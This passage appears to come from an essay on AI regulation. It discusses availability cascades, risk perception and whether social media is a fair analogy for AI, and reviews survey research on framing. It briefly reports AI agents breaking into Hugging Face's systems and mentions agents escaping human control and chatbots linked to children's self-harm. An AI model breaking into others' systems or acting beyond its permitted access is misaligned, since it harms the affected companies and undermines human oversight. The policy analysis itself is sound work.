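The same calculation gives a 31% chance that the group will wrongly end up calm about a dangerous technology. A cascade can therefore lead to too little regulation as easily as too much. Investors who are reassured by one another's enthusiasm for AI may also be in a cascade.

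Kuran and Sunstein accept that these campaigns can do good, but propose to limit the harm by insulating civil servants from sudden public demands and creating a public database of scientific information about risks. The psychologist Paul Slovic objects to the idea that experts see the true risk while the public merely reacts. People also care whether they chose a risk, whether they can control it and whether those who profit from it are the ones in danger, and expected deaths measure none of this. Sunstein (2001) maintains in *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, that sensible law will follow statistical evidence rather than ordinary people's judgements.

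Sunstein's advice is practical for chatbots and driverless cars, because officials can collect such evidence. A database would show, for instance, how often driverless cars injure people compared with human drivers on the same roads. There are no statistics on the worst risks from advanced AI, so an official who waits for statistics is in effect treating those risks as small.

In his post *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen calls the concept the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. But the story that frightened regulators killed nuclear power is also a vivid case that people repeat to one another, and it leaves out the cancelled reactor orders of the 1970s. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) advises people who want AI rules to make AI's harms more prominent, citing successful campaigns on civil rights, climate and gun rights. It also notes that technology companies are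 copying the cryptocurrency industry's successful political spending, which could weaken the effect of public alarm on lawmakers.

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. The break-in may have led to the events that followed. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Blumenthal dismissed the pledges as unenforceable (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). The hearing ended without agreement.

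Hawley responded by treating AI as an ordinary product. He wants companies that design agents recklessly, and users who deploy them recklessly, to pay for the damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He declined to say whether AI threatens humanity's existence. His proposal was a fairly measured reaction to a real break-in, and it would cost a careful company little. Public alarm had some basis in this case, and two months later it had led to promises and bills but no federal law.

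### Working through the social media analogy

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught policymakers at Harvard, developed a simple way to check an analogy before acting on it. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they advise first listing what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, then writing down how the remembered case resembles it and how it differs. They thought officials usually skip both steps and go straight to deciding what to do.

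As of late 2026, AI agents have broken into another company's systems, some parents blame chatbots for their children's deaths, and the main federal safety commitments are voluntary. It is unclear how often chatbots harm vulnerable people rather than help them, and whether companies can reliably control agents that work faster than people can supervise. Senators who cite social media also assume that AI's harms will become harder to fix with time, that AI companies will put growth before safety, and that Congress would have written good rules for social media if it had acted sooner.

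The last presumption is doubtful, because Congress did act early on one problem. In 1998 it required websites to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. Many social media companies responded by banning children that young, but many children lied about their age, so the law protected some data but did not keep children off the sites.

| Point of comparison | Social media | Current AI | Alike? |
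| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | A few large ones dominate, including Meta and Google | A few large ones lead, including Meta and Google | Largely |
| Harm to children | Parents blame the sites for exploitation and self-harm | Parents blame chatbots for self-harm and suicide | Yes |
| Companies' attitude to rules | Facebook's chief executive asked for new internet rules in 2019 | Chief executives ask for oversight and signed a voluntary accord in 2026 | Yes |
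| Source of harmful content | Mostly other users, though the sites choose what to promote | The system itself produces it | No |
| Ability to act alone | Very little | Agents can carry out long tasks, including break-ins | No |
| Worst harm experts fear | Serious harm spread over many people and years | A sudden catastrophe as well as gradual harm | No |

The similarities between social media and chatbots mostly concern children and the companies' incentives, so social media is a reasonable guide to whether voluntary promises will protect children who use chatbots. One difference strengthens the case for liability, because a company has a weaker excuse for words its own system wrote than for words a stranger posted.

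The comparison with social media is much less useful for agents that escape control, because social media had no equivalent. A senator who wants the government to license the most advanced models needs an argument based on those models, or a comparison with industries where one failure can kill many people. Congress managed without strict rules for the early internet, but that is weak evidence that it can do the same with agents.

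Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new evidence would change one's mind. They took this question from 1976, when American officials who remembered the deadly influenza of 1918 vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, wanted to know what evidence would justify holding back. A senator who wants early AI rules might answer that existing law would be enough if courts regularly compensated people harmed by chatbots. An opponent might agree to binding rules if companies broke the September accord. Someone who can't name such evidence is probably using the analogy to defend a decision they have already made.

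### Whether analogies change support for AI rules

No published survey experiment seems to have tested whether reminding people of social media, nuclear power or any other historical case changes their support for AI rules, although researchers have done several kinds of closely related work.

In December 2025, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries, including the United States, China and India. It asked them to choose between policies whose features varied at random, such as whether government or industry would be in charge. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI and tended to prefer public oversight to self-regulation. Such broad support makes it less likely that Americans' memory of congressional failure explains most of the demand for rules, though people elsewhere have their own complaints about social media.

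FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three surveys of 7,867 American adults, conducted in 2022 and 2023. Participants read either a short message about AI or no message, then answered questions, including some about their support for policies to prevent harm. The messages used definitions and metaphors, such as the idea that AI amplifies society's biases. That metaphor compares AI to an object rather than a past case, so this kind of test can't show the effect of recalling a policy failure.

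*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors that Americans used for AI over a year. People who described AI as a thief tended to trust it less. An experiment would give stronger evidence of whether the metaphor lowers trust, because these people may have distrusted AI first and chosen the metaphor to match.

Historical analogies do persuade people about foreign policy. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three studies with 4,444 participants, which found that Americans had more confidence in a leader's decision when the leader supported it with a historical analogy. This fits Gilovich's finding that even irrelevant resemblances to past crises can influence students' recommendations. But people can trust a leader more without wanting a different policy, and voters may know less about foreign crises than about the social media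 they use every day.

The easiest design to copy is that of *Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?* (Boscarino, 2016), which used a survey of 2,544 American adults to study how comparisons with past accidents affect attitudes to nuclear power. An AI version could randomly remind some people of social media, others of nuclear power's decline and others of neither. Another group should read the same argument, for instance that rules become harder to introduce once people depend on a technology, without the historical case. If that group's views changed just as much, the historical case would add nothing to the argument's effect.
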